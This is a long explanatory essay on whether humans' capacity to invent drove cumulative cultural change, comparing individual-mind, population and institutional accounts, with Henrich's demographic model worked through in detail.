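# The human capacity to invent: did it drive cultural change, and what would it mean to automate it?

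## What the claim says and what would count against it

Some writers think humanity's most consequential achievement is the capacity to keep inventing, which produced writing about 5,000 years ago, the steam engine about 300 years ago, and the other inventions usually ranked among the most important. Psychologists, anthropologists and economists have all defended some form of this claim. They disagree about whether the capacity resides in the individual mind, in populations whose members learn from one another, or in institutions such as the patent and the research laboratory. Estimates of its age range from about 300 to about 100,000 years.

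### Invention, innovation and the ratchet

*Not by transmission alone* (Perry, Carter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "invention" from "innovation", which people use as near synonyms in everyday speech. An invention is the creation of a new behaviour or, among people, also of a new tool or idea. An innovation is an invention that has spread widely through a group and become a stable part of what its members do, and the word also refers to the process by which this happens. Diffusion is the spread of an invention from those who have it to those who do not.

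Perry and colleagues make the first of these definitions deliberately broad. An individual invents when it does something it has never done or seen before, whether by solving a problem, by a lucky accident, or by copying someone else incorrectly. The result need not be useful. Some capuchin monkeys test their social bonds by putting their fingers in each other's eye sockets, a custom that would have looked like a mistake the first time.

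Plenty of animals invent in this sense, so the claim about humanity has to rest on something narrower. The usual candidate is cumulative culture, in which people keep improvements and build on them until the result exceeds what any one person could invent alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain the gulf between human and animal repertoires. The mechanism is called the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, because the group keeps each improvement and the next inventor starts from there.

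In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) break the process into four steps. Someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Many animal traditions stop before the cycle repeats. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but they don't build on the behaviour.

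The dinner fork is a small example of the ratchet. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* lists it, with the paper clip, among simple objects that went through a succession of inferior versions before one design prevailed. The modern fork could emerge without anyone foreseeing it, as long as each maker copied an earlier version and changed something, and diners preferred the better versions.

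### Three places to put the capacity

In *The Origins of Invention and Its Link with Autism*, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen (2026) locates the capacity to invent in the individual mind. He argues that the brain of *Homo sapiens* changed between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago, producing an ability he calls "generative invention", and that earlier humans, whose simple stone tools changed little in over two million years, lacked it. He traces this ability to systemizing, his term for looking for "if-and-then" patterns and testing them by changing one element at a time. His main example is a bone flute about 40,000 years old. If someone blows down the bone and covers a hole, then the flute plays one note, and uncovering the hole changes the note.

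Other researchers attribute the same objects to groups. They think the capacity to invent belongs to a connected population, which Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* traces its output to how sociable people are, how faithfully they copy, and how varied their ideas and practices are. On this view, individual cleverness can be modest and need not vary much from place to place. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, in a passage that Mesoudi and Thornton reproduce, point out that the same brain lets the !Kung San learn to find water and make arrow poison in the Kalahari and the Inuit learn to live on Arctic ice.

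Economists tend to mean something much more recent, a deliberate method that societies acquired in modern times. Alfred North Whitehead had this method in mind when he called the method of invention the nineteenth century's greatest invention. The economist Paul Romer uses the term "meta-idea" for an idea about how to produce and pass on other ideas. In *Economic Growth*, he suggests that meta-ideas may be the most important ideas of all, and credits the British with the modern patent and North Americans with the research university. On the website Edge, Howard Rheingold, the founder of Electric Minds, explicitly contrasted the system behind modern technology with biology, describing it as "invented, not evolved" and as having emerged over the past three centuries.

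### From stone hammers to laboratories

Most of the prehistoric dates in this timeline come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), which dates each of 103 cultural traits to when it appears consistently rather than to the oldest disputed find. The dates for *Homo sapiens*, the flute, farming, writing and the wheel come from Baron-Cohen, and those for patents, universities and grants come from Romer.

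| When | What appears |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Stone hammers |
| 2.6 million years ago | Oldowan tools, mostly simple flakes and cores |
| 1.7 million years ago | Acheulean tools, among them the two-sided handaxe |
| 500,000 to 400,000 years ago | Tools with handles; control of fire |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |
| 140,000 to 110,000 years ago | Ornaments, formal burial, engraved abstract marks |
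| 80,000 to 65,000 years ago | Pierced beads, bone arrow points, bows |
| 45,000 to 40,000 years ago | Eyed needles, tallies, pictures of recognisable things, the flute |
| 13,000 years ago | Farming |
| 5,000 years ago | Writing, the wheel |
| 17th century | The modern patent |
| 19th century | The research university; later, the industrial research laboratory |
| 20th century | Competitive grants for basic research |

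Baron-Cohen's turning point falls around the pierced beads and the bows, while the method version puts it in the last three rows. The population version has no single row, because its supporters expect a spurt wherever population or contact grew.

The date of a single innovation depends heavily on the criterion used. Baron-Cohen dates the first sewing needles to 23,000 years ago, while Colagè and d'Errico date eyed needles to 45,000 years ago, so an argument based on one artefact is fragile. The overall acceleration is harder to dismiss. Of the 103 traits Colagè and d'Errico list, 52 became established within the last 100,000 years, about 3 per cent of the period covered, compared with 11 in the 100,000 years before that. They selected the traits as key innovations, so the list is not a complete count. But they checked whether poor preservation could have distorted the order, and found no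 significant link between a trait's age and how well it survives or how easily archaeologists spot it.

### The objection that the claim is trivial

In *What Is the Most Important Invention in the Past Two Thousand Years?*, the literary agent John Brockman (1999) published more than a hundred answers to that question. The linguist George Lakoff, replying on Edge, ranked inventions by type. He put gadgets such as the printing press lowest, followed by particular products of thought such as Gödel's theorem, then general ones such as democracy and the scientific method. He ranked the "Idea of an Idea", the notion that people can deliberately construct new ideas, highest because, he argued, every other invention causally depended on it.

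This argument makes the capacity's high rank too easy to establish. If a capacity was necessary for every invention, it gets credit for everything those inventions achieved, so it cannot rank below any of them, whatever an excavation or experiment might find. The same reasoning would put memory, hands or a reliable food supply above every invention, since inventors needed those too. It also can't establish what ranks highest, because someone can always name a further thing on which the top-ranked one depended.

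Lakoff made the answer testable by dating the Idea of an Idea to roughly 2,500 years ago, at least in the West. Farming, the wheel and writing are all far older, so the Idea of an Idea cannot have been necessary for invention in Perry and colleagues' sense, which includes accidents. At most, it was necessary for some narrower class of things that people consciously set out to devise. The broader claim about inventive capacity also needs a date and a definition so that it can be tested against evidence.

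### How to make it testable

One way to repair the claim is to rank the capacity to invent against other human capacities rather than against its own products. People also talk, imitate and cooperate to an unusual degree, and researchers have argued for the importance of each. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, treat faithful copying and innovation as equally important to the ratchet. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* derives cumulative culture from the ability to act jointly with others. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasize the social life of foragers, who cooperate with unrelated people and often move between camps.

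The disagreement about language is partly about dates. Colagè and d'Errico place the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Baron-Cohen holds that systemizing made syntax possible, among other things. If modern language was already in place 100,000 years ago, its syntax cannot have come from a later change in the brain.

Inventiveness and social learning are worth comparing because, in nature, an animal can have one without much of the other. Perry and colleagues suggest that octopuses and their relatives may be extremely inventive as individuals but have little capacity, or little use, for learning from one another. If so, an octopus's inventions would be lost when it died. A species that copied perfectly but never invented anything would have nothing new to copy. Carr, Kendal and Flynn (2016), in *Eureka!*, call innovation and social learning two sides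 of the same coin. Asking which contributes more is like asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a field, but we can still ask which of them changed when the field got bigger. The useful question is therefore which change raised the rate of innovation, meaning the number of new things that became established in a given period.

A change can matter in two ways. It can be a condition for faster change, or it can set the pace. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, draw a closely related distinction between "threshold" and "gradient" causes in human evolution. Their clearest example of a threshold is the old hypothesis that the spread of grassland in Africa started the human line on its separate course. Even if that is right, the grassland posed no new problem once the ancestral population had adapted to it, so it cannot explain why human traits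 kept changing in the same direction for two million years. A gradient is a problem that keeps growing because each response to it helps create a harder version.

By this standard, a single change in the brain 70,000 or more years ago looks like a condition. It could have made farming and laboratories possible, but it doesn't explain why farming arrived 13,000 years ago and laboratories in the nineteenth century. The population version includes a feedback, because inventions that feed more people also increase the number of inventors. Ben-Dor and Barkai accept cumulative culture as a candidate gradient, but they think it amplified a trend whose direction had another cause, and they propose the shrinking size of the animals that people hunted. So a change in the brain may have been the condition for invention, while population growth set the pace. But Baron-Cohen makes a stronger claim, that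 the rate of invention itself took off at the date he gives.

Ben-Dor and Barkai also ask that evidence for a driver be independent of the response the driver is meant to explain. This is awkward for the individual-mind version, because Baron-Cohen infers the new mental ability largely from beads, bows and flutes, and then uses the ability to explain them. He has separate genetic evidence that systemizing is partly heritable in people alive today, but that doesn't show when the ability arose. The population version is circular in the same way when researchers estimate ancient population sizes from the quantity of artefacts left behind.

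### What each version predicts

The individual-mind version predicts one large burst of invention, soon after the proposed change in the brain and among the humans who had it. Sophisticated tools or ornaments from well before 100,000 years ago would count against it, as would similar work by other human species. The population version predicts several accelerations at different dates in different regions, each following a rise in population or contact, and some reversals too. A sustained burst among small, isolated groups would count against it. The method version predicts that the sharpest rise in invention came after patents, research universities and laboratories, and came first where people set them up first. Equally fast progress without such institutions would count against it, as would a large increase in organised research that didn't speed up progress, unless discoveries had meanwhile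 become harder to make.

The versions also differ over who does the inventing. Baron-Cohen expects inventors to be a minority with an unusually strong drive to systemize. He estimates that the extreme group, whose systemizing is much stronger than their empathy, makes up about 3 per cent of the population, and he includes Isaac Newton and Thomas Edison in it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't need a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a specific neuron. On that view, innovations come mostly from luck and the recombining of existing ideas, and if one inventor had died young, another would probably have made the same invention. Supporters of the method version expect inventors to be trained people in organisations that exist to produce discoveries. Romer, in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, calls people with specialised problem-solving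 skills the essential input into discovery.

The predictions differ most when a population shrinks. If the capacity to invent belongs to each individual mind, a smaller group has fewer inventors and invents more slowly, but its members remain as able as before and should be able to replace much of what they lose. The population version predicts that people will lose techniques they already had. Mesoudi and Thornton describe a model of Henrich's in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member and makes errors, a few of which happen to improve on the original. A large group produces enough of these improvements to maintain or raise its level of skill, but a group that is too small becomes less skilled over time. The standard example is the disappearance of complex tools in Tasmania.

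In the method version, population size matters less than the number of trained researchers and how well the institutions that employ them work. A country with a shrinking population could keep up its pace of invention by educating a larger share of its people, but would slow down if it let the number of researchers fall. Romer noted in 2016 that population growth in the United States and Western Europe had dropped so fast that their populations would probably level off during this century and might start to decline.

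## The case that an inventive kind of mind came first

Perry and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected invention, even though a group can copy only what somebody has already done. If culture evolves in roughly Darwin's sense, it needs a supply of new behaviours, a way of passing them on, and a process that establishes a few and drops the rest. Most research has dealt with how behaviours are passed on and become established. Most models let new behaviours appear at random, as mutations do in genetics, so they don't explain why one species produces so many more than another.

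This is a good reason to look at individual minds, but it doesn't favour any special kind of mind. Perry and colleagues count copying errors and lucky accidents as inventions, and a population might need no other kind. Anyone who thinks an inventive mind came first has to show that people produce novelty in a way that other animals don't. Simon Baron-Cohen tried to show this in *The Pattern Seekers* (2020).

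### The if-and-then loop

Baron-Cohen proposes that people have a brain circuit, the systemizing mechanism, that looks for "if-and-then" patterns. The "if" is a starting state, the "and" is something that happens to it, and the "then" is the result. In an example from Baron-Cohen (2006), if a hydrangea is an Ayesha and the soil is acidic, then the flowers are blue. In neutral soil they are purple, and in alkaline soil they are pink. A gardener who moves an Ayesha from soil to soil learns how soil affects its colour. Repeating the trial with an Annabelle, which stays white in all three soils, shows that the effect depends on the variety.

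He thinks farming began in much the same way. *‘The Pattern Seekers’ links human invention* (Wallis, 2020) retells his example, in which someone notices seeds sprouting on damp, sunny ground. The "if" is a seed landing on wet earth, the "and" is sunshine, and the "then" is a sprout. At this stage the pattern is only a guess, because the sprouting might be due to the moisture, the sun, or neither.

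The observer might start by dropping the same kind of seed on two sunny patches, one damp and one dry. Only the damp patch sprouts, so moisture matters, which suggests watering the ground when it doesn't rain. Next, the observer waters both patches but weeds only one. The weeded patch does better, so weeding becomes another "and". After a third round, in which both patches get water and weeding and one also gets dung, the observer has a recipe for a crop.

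The method depends on changing one thing at a time. If the observer had started watering and weeding in the same week, a better crop would not have shown which one helped. Each result also suggests another trial, so the process has no natural end, which is why Baron-Cohen calls the ability "generative". As he says in Behavioral Scientist's *Exploring the Links Between Autism and Invention*, "We don't just invent once, we're generating nonstop." In the British Academy's *Leaders in SHAPE*, he adds that someone who has taken a system apart can sometimes reassemble the pieces in a new way. That fits what Perry and colleagues report about human inventors, who mostly combine existing solutions, as the makers of the camera phone did with a camera and a phone.

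Baron-Cohen accepts that other animals learn a great deal. A monkey can learn that hitting a nut with a hammer gets at the food inside, and monkeys and birds can link many such steps. He calls this associative learning, and he thinks these animals never change a step just to see what happens. Children on skateboards make such changes for hours without anyone telling them to practise. He also doesn't think invention requires language, since some people who have lost their speech to a stroke, and some autistic people who speak very little, still play with patterns and invent.

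Baron-Cohen dates the mechanism to between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago, but he is less definite about how it arose. Asked about its origin in a Behavioral Scientist interview, he said that the brain might have changed abruptly or in small steps, and that no evidence settles the matter. This is a large concession, because only an abrupt change would explain a sudden burst of invention by itself. If the mechanism built up in small steps, earlier humans should have had some of it, and the burst would need another cause.

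### What questionnaires and genes can show

The book's claims about autism drew the most attention. Baron-Cohen argues that autistic people tend to be unusually strong systemizers and that the genes behind systemizing overlap with those behind autism. He concludes that autistic people have contributed heavily to invention ever since the systemizing mechanism appeared.

Baron-Cohen's survey evidence comes from a study he carried out with Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2018), *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences*. They analysed questionnaires from 671,606 people, of whom 36,648 reported an autism diagnosis. Participants came through the website of a British television documentary, "Are you autistic?". They rated themselves on short forms that included ten questions about systemizing and ten about empathy. On the systemizing form, which has a maximum of 20, autistic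 men averaged 8.1 and other men 6.7, while autistic women averaged 7.1 and other women 5.5.

Szakal and Crespi (2026), in *Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females*, later pooled 34 studies with more than 1.2 million participants. The table gives the gap between autistic and non-autistic people in both analyses as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A minus sign means autistic people scored lower.

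| | Systemizing, men | Systemizing, women | Empathy, men | Empathy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.41 | −0.51 |
| Szakal and Crespi | 0.32 | 0.68 | −1.48 | −1.87 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average autistic man scores higher than about 63 per cent of non-autistic men on systemizing (d = 0.32) and lower than about 93 per cent of them on empathy (d = −1.48). Szakal and Crespi consider this strong support for the theory that autism combines high systemizing with low empathy. But the theory of invention depends on the systemizing gap, which is much smaller than the empathy gap in the pooled studies.

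The genetic evidence comes from Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2019), in *Social and non-social autism symptoms and trait domains are genetically dissociable*. They compared the DNA of 51,564 customers of the testing company 23andMe with their answers to a 75-question questionnaire on systemizing. Common genetic variants accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The genetic correlation between systemizing and autism, which measures how far the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise the other, was 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. Baron-Cohen described this to Behavioral Scientist as "about 26 percent overlap", which is misleading because a correlation is not a share of genes in common. Squaring the correlation shows that the genetic influences on one trait account for about 7 per cent of the genetic variation in the other.

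The correlation is probably real, and of the psychiatric conditions that Warrier and colleagues tested, only autism had a significant link to systemizing. But they found no significant genetic link between systemizing and social traits such as empathy. Among 2,221 autistic people, those with more of the genetic variants associated with systemizing had more repetitive behaviour but no more social difficulty. So the genetics connect systemizing with the non-social side of autism rather than with the condition as a whole.

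Greenberg and colleagues also found that, among people without an autism diagnosis, those who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored higher on the 20-point systemizing form. The difference was 1.27 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, after adjustment for sex, age, education and region. These workers also had slightly more autistic traits. In his British Academy talk, Baron-Cohen called this "a little hint" of a link with the aptitude for invention. But autistic people were no more likely than others to have such jobs. Baron-Cohen could reply that most autistic adults are unemployed despite their talents, so employment figures don't reflect their abilities. That is a fair point, but it also makes job titles a poor measure of inventive talent.

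This evidence can't date a change in the brain, because everyone in the survey belongs to *Homo sapiens* and, on Baron-Cohen's theory, has the systemizing mechanism. The scores show that some people are keener on systems than others, but his claim about prehistory concerns a difference between our species and earlier ones. An interest in systems could lead people into engineering, but years of engineering could also make them more interested in systems. The surveys and the genetics do establish that systemizing varies and is partly heritable, so natural selection could have acted on it.

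Even the figure of about 3 per cent for extreme systemizers depends on a chosen cutoff. Greenberg and colleagues put each person's empathy and systemizing scores on a common scale, subtracted the first from the second, and gave the label to roughly the top 2.5 per cent. The questionnaire can't show whether these people form a distinct group, or whether inventors come from among them.

### Is the pattern too loose?

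In the Washington Examiner's *Is autism the engine of history?* (2020), the critic Adrian Nathan West complains that Baron-Cohen is selective about what counts as if-and-then thinking. West objects that a bassist who presses a string at a particular fret to get a particular note qualifies, but a crow that drops stones into a glass to raise the water and reach a floating piece of meat does not. The pianist Glenn Gould's habit of rocking back and forth also qualifies, although elephants and apes rock too.

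West is right that the if-and-then form excludes almost nothing, since any action with a result fits it. The Spectator illustrates the pattern with someone who finds the right stone, cracks off the edge and has an axe. Wallis reports another of Baron-Cohen's examples, a sharpened flint on a pole. People were making handaxes 1.7 million years ago and putting handles on tools at least 400,000 years ago, so if these examples show systemizing, the date of 100,000 years ago is too recent.

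Baron-Cohen's best reply is to drop the sentence as his criterion and keep the loop. He could say that earlier humans made good axes but didn't go on varying them, and that the crow solves its problem and stops. This criterion is much better because it requires someone to alter one element, compare the results and continue from the better one. But it also blurs the line between people and animals. Perry and colleagues cite an experiment in which wild hyenas tried to get food out of a puzzle box, and the best predictor of success was how many different techniques a hyena tried. Trying many techniques isn't a controlled comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that other species don't experiment at all.

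West also doubts that anyone invented farming. People settled near rivers where edible plants grew wild, and over many generations they learned to manage the plants and then to cultivate them. If that is how it happened, a different person may have carried out each round of the seed example, centuries apart. The loop would still describe what happened, but nobody would have needed to understand the whole of it. Doyle (2020), in *Telling a human story*, raises a related worry, that the book gives little attention to environment and culture, and notes that archaeologists and primatologists have disputed its timeline. She is much more positive about its treatment of autism as a difference with strengths.

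The evidence about the inventors themselves is anecdotal. Baron-Cohen describes the odd habits of people such as Edison, who nicknamed his first two children Dot and Dash, but Wallis points out that he doesn't explicitly call any historical inventor autistic. West objects that the book contains no example of an autistic person who significantly affected history. Baron-Cohen could give up the autism claim and keep the rest of his theory, since a mechanism that all humans share doesn't depend on who has the most of it. But he would lose nearly all his quantitative evidence and have to rely on his reading of the artefacts.

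### Pinker's cognitive niche

The case for the individual mind doesn't require a new brain circuit or a single date of origin. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is better off keeping it. Plants evolve poisons and prey evolve speed, while the animals that eat them evolve livers to break down the poisons and claws to catch the prey. Each side needs many generations to respond. Humans can work out a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, too quickly for other species to evolve a defence. Pinker calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

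His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They fill it with smoke from burning termite nest, find the other exits by watching where the smoke comes out, and seal them. Then they listen for the animal and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so the others could hear where it stopped. They marked the spot, measured the distance with the vine and found the armadillo at the first attempt. The hunters had inherited some of this know-how and improvised the rest.

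Pinker's account combines causal reasoning with two other abilities, language and cooperation with people who aren't relatives, and each of the three makes the other two more valuable. Teaching someone to fish, unlike giving them a fish, leaves the teacher with as much as before. Language makes this kind of sharing easy, which encourages people to cooperate, and cooperation gives them a reason to share what they know. Pinker therefore expects the three to have evolved together and gradually, from early ancestors who walked upright, lived in groups and ate a varied diet, before "exploding" in modern humans. This fits the long record of stone tools better than Baron-Cohen's theory does, though it gives less reason to expect a jump at any particular date.

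Pinker also proposes a test that doesn't rely on artefacts. If he is right, many genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of natural selection in the human line. A theory that relies on one large mutation, or on culture alone, would not predict this. He names a few candidates, including FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech and grammar, but these are a small sample for a theory about many genes. Signs of selection also wouldn't show that the genes spread because they made people better inventors. Still, Baron-Cohen's account of prehistory lacks this kind of independent evidence.

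He does not think such minds take naturally to science. People's untrained ideas about motion resemble medieval physics, and in most times and places they have counted "one, two, many". They think about abstract subjects using ideas from concrete ones, for example by treating a changing quantity as an object moving through space. This could help to explain why people who were clever enough to outwit animals went tens of thousands of years without laboratory science.

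Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that Pinker overrates what individuals can work out. They cite Sir John Franklin's expedition, which spent the winter of 1846 trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin's men all died, although they had a large library, three years' food and, presumably, the same reasoning powers as the Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his crew.

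The comparison shows that intelligence wasn't enough, but Pinker never claimed that people manage without learning from each other, and two desperate years are a poor test of what people could invent in a thousand. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are harder for him to explain. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost the kayak, the bow and the fishing spear. The survivors remembered these tools and had good reason to want them back, but couldn't work out how to make them for about 40 years. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them. Somebody must have invented the kayak, probably in many steps, but capable people who knew it was possible couldn't repeat those steps in a generation.

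### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch makes a larger claim for the individual mind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can create any explanation that anything could create. The idea comes from computing. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program that any other computer can run, so a better machine does the same kind of thing faster. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in the same way, but for explanations. The Deep Dish's *weaponised autism as the font of human creativity* traces Deutsch's view to the philosopher Karl Popper and compares it with Baron-Cohen's.

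Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is grieving for her daughter. A storyteller could substitute another god or another grief, and the story would account for winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. The farmer in Baron-Cohen's example learns a rule that dung helps, which is useful but is not an explanation. Someone who knew why dung helps could work out what else might have the same effect.

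If people have always had this ability, they used it very little for most of their history. Deutsch argues that most societies suppressed it. Their customs lasted by discouraging people from questioning them, and people used their creativity to work out exactly what others expected. He suggests that creativity evolved for this purpose. A child can't learn a custom just by repeating an adult's movements. It has to guess what the adult is trying to do, and that guess is a creative act. If so, accurate copying and invention draw on the same ability, and it makes little sense to ask which came first.

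The claim that people can explain anything explainable is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on a lack of time or knowledge. The claim about suppression is easier to test, provided someone can measure how harshly a society treated new ideas without inferring it from how few it had. The Polar Inuit count against it as a general explanation. They took up the kayak as soon as visitors reintroduced it, so hostility to new things can hardly explain the 40 years they spent without one. Deutsch could answer that accepting a tool visitors have already proved is easier than tolerating years of failed attempts at home. But a simpler explanation is that the people who knew how to build kayaks had died, and the group was too small and isolated to replace their knowledge.

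## The case that populations, rather than individuals, do the inventing

If the Polar Inuit went without kayaks because the people who could build them had died, the skill belonged to the group as much as to anyone in it. Boyd and colleagues think the same is true of most of the knowledge people need to survive. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend the argument from keeping knowledge to creating it. They argue that inventions mostly come from people who copy each other, make mistakes and combine what they have picked up. They reject Pinker's picture of invention, in which "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and produces something new. In their view, the inventors we remember were people who had come across the right ideas to combine.

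### Why copying has to do more than save effort

Culture saves work because once one person figures out how to make a good bow, everyone else can get the design with little effort. But Boyd and colleagues argue that this saving alone can't make a population better at adapting.

Suppose a few people start copying in a population where everyone else works things out alone. The copiers get the same information without the effort, so they do better and natural selection favours copying. As copying becomes more common, more copiers copy other copiers, and a behaviour passes through more people after someone last tested it against the world. By then the climate or the animals people hunt may have changed. Copying keeps spreading until the harm from out-of-date information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. At that point people are no better off, on average, than if nobody copied.

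So culture has to help a population produce better information, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy, and copy others when it isn't. They can also keep small improvements, which are much easier to find than large ones. About half of all tiny random changes to a decent but imperfect bow will make it better, whereas a big random change will probably ruin it. Finally, learners can compare several teachers and copy the most successful, even if they don't know why that person succeeds.

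### Luck, recombination and small improvements

Muthukrishna and Henrich name three main sources of innovation. The first is luck. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and noticed that it got tougher instead of melting, which led to the hard rubber in tyres. Many people must have spoiled rubber before him, but Goodyear had learned about the material's problems at the Roxbury India Rubber Company, so he could see why the accident mattered.

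The second source is recombination, in which someone puts existing ideas together in a new way. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population and travelling widely among islands. The third source is a series of small improvements. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan modified the design and made it a commercial success.

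All three sources contributed to the keel of the Greenland kayak, whose history Boyd and colleagues retell. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which didn't help. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, partly under water, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their rudders were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into the modern keel.

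Nobody designed that keel, so it doesn't fit Pinker's picture. But the keel still depended on Reimer, who noticed a problem and tried one device after another, much as Baron-Cohen's systemizers do. The story is better evidence that a good design can emerge without a designer than that inventive people don't matter.

Examples like these also can't show how much each source contributes. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they know of no systematic comparison of how often luck was responsible, and a list of famous accidents leaves out everything people found through slow, steady work. The evidence for recombination is better. Researchers have reconstructed family trees for the parts of bicycles and portable radios, which show that later models combined components from different designs.

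### Three levers on the rate of innovation

According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, three things determine how well these sources work. The first is sociality, which is the number of people in a population and how well connected they are. The second is transmission fidelity, or how accurately people copy one another. It improves with teaching, writing and a longer childhood, and when the steps of a technique become simpler. The third is variety, which is how much people differ in what they believe, know and do.

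Some of the evidence for the first and last levers is correlational. Larger cities have more patents and more inventors per person than smaller ones, and across 68 countries, those with a wider spread of values and beliefs tended to innovate more. Neither correlation establishes the cause, since ambitious inventors move to cities and rich countries may tolerate more disagreement. The theory also implies that welfare programmes can encourage invention, because people who won't starve if they fail can take more risks and rely less on their relatives. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research linking the introduction of food stamps in the United States to more new businesses.

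Muthukrishna argued in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that "to be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." He granted that people differ in raw skill, but thought that someone like Steve Jobs stood out because of exposure to new and different ideas.

### Henrich's model

The copying model behind the Tasmanian example comes from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) and provides the mathematical argument for sociality. In the model, N people practise a craft such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them.

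Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the upper end. Two numbers describe it. The first, a, is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill, and it is large for a craft that is hard to copy. The second, b, measures how widely the results are spread.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in three steps:

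1. In a Gumbel distribution, the average is 0.577b above the most common value, because the long upper tail pulls it up. The best of N people is expected to be b × (0.577 + ln N) above the most common value, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore b × ln N above the average.
2. The next generation copies that person. Its most common result is a below the teacher, and its average is 0.577b above its most common result. The new average is therefore a − 0.577b below the teacher.
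3. Average skill changes by the teacher's lead over the old average minus the learners' shortfall:

change in average skill = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from choosing the next teacher among many learners. Skill grows only if the gain is larger, which requires N to exceed e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is seven times b, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A group of 700 would slowly improve and a group of 500 would slowly get worse, even though the people in both were equally able.

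| Copying loss divided by spread (a/b) | Learners needed before skill grows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The same fall in population can therefore push a difficult craft into decline while an easy one keeps improving, so the model predicts that a shrinking group will lose its most complex techniques first.

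The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the model needs unrealistically large copying losses. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered with a hypothetical archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices, with a at 120 and b at 20, and the best graduate becomes the next grandmaster. By the formula, the most common score in the class is 30, but the best student should score about 180, so the standard rises by about 30 points with each class. Henrich then considers a class of 10, in which the best student would score about 88, and the best student in the following class about 25.

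The example also shows how sensitive the threshold is to b. Henrich says that most of the 1,000 graduates score between 20 and 40, but with b at 20 only about 35 per cent would score in that range. For just over half to do so, b would have to be about 13. The best student would then score about 127, less than the grandmaster, and the large school would decline too. Nobody can tell whether a real craft is above or below the threshold without measuring a and b, which Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists would do.

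### What the model assumes

The boldest assumption is that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person in the whole population. Henrich defends it as conservative because it makes it harder for him to show that small populations lose techniques. If learners can reach only the best person nearby, the effective N is smaller and skills are more likely to decay. This is a good defence when explaining why skills disappear, but the assumption is generous when explaining why large populations progress, because a net-maker can't compare all the net-makers on a continent. The N in the formula is the number of learners in contact with each other, which may be far below the census population or, where neighbouring groups mix, well above the size of any one group.

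People also learn from their parents, who are rarely the most skilled people in the population. Henrich models this by having a proportion p of learners copy the most skilled person while the rest copy a parent. Skill then changes at p times the original rate, and the threshold stays the same. This result assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If children also lose some skill when they copy their parents, the conditions for growth are stricter than his equation implies.

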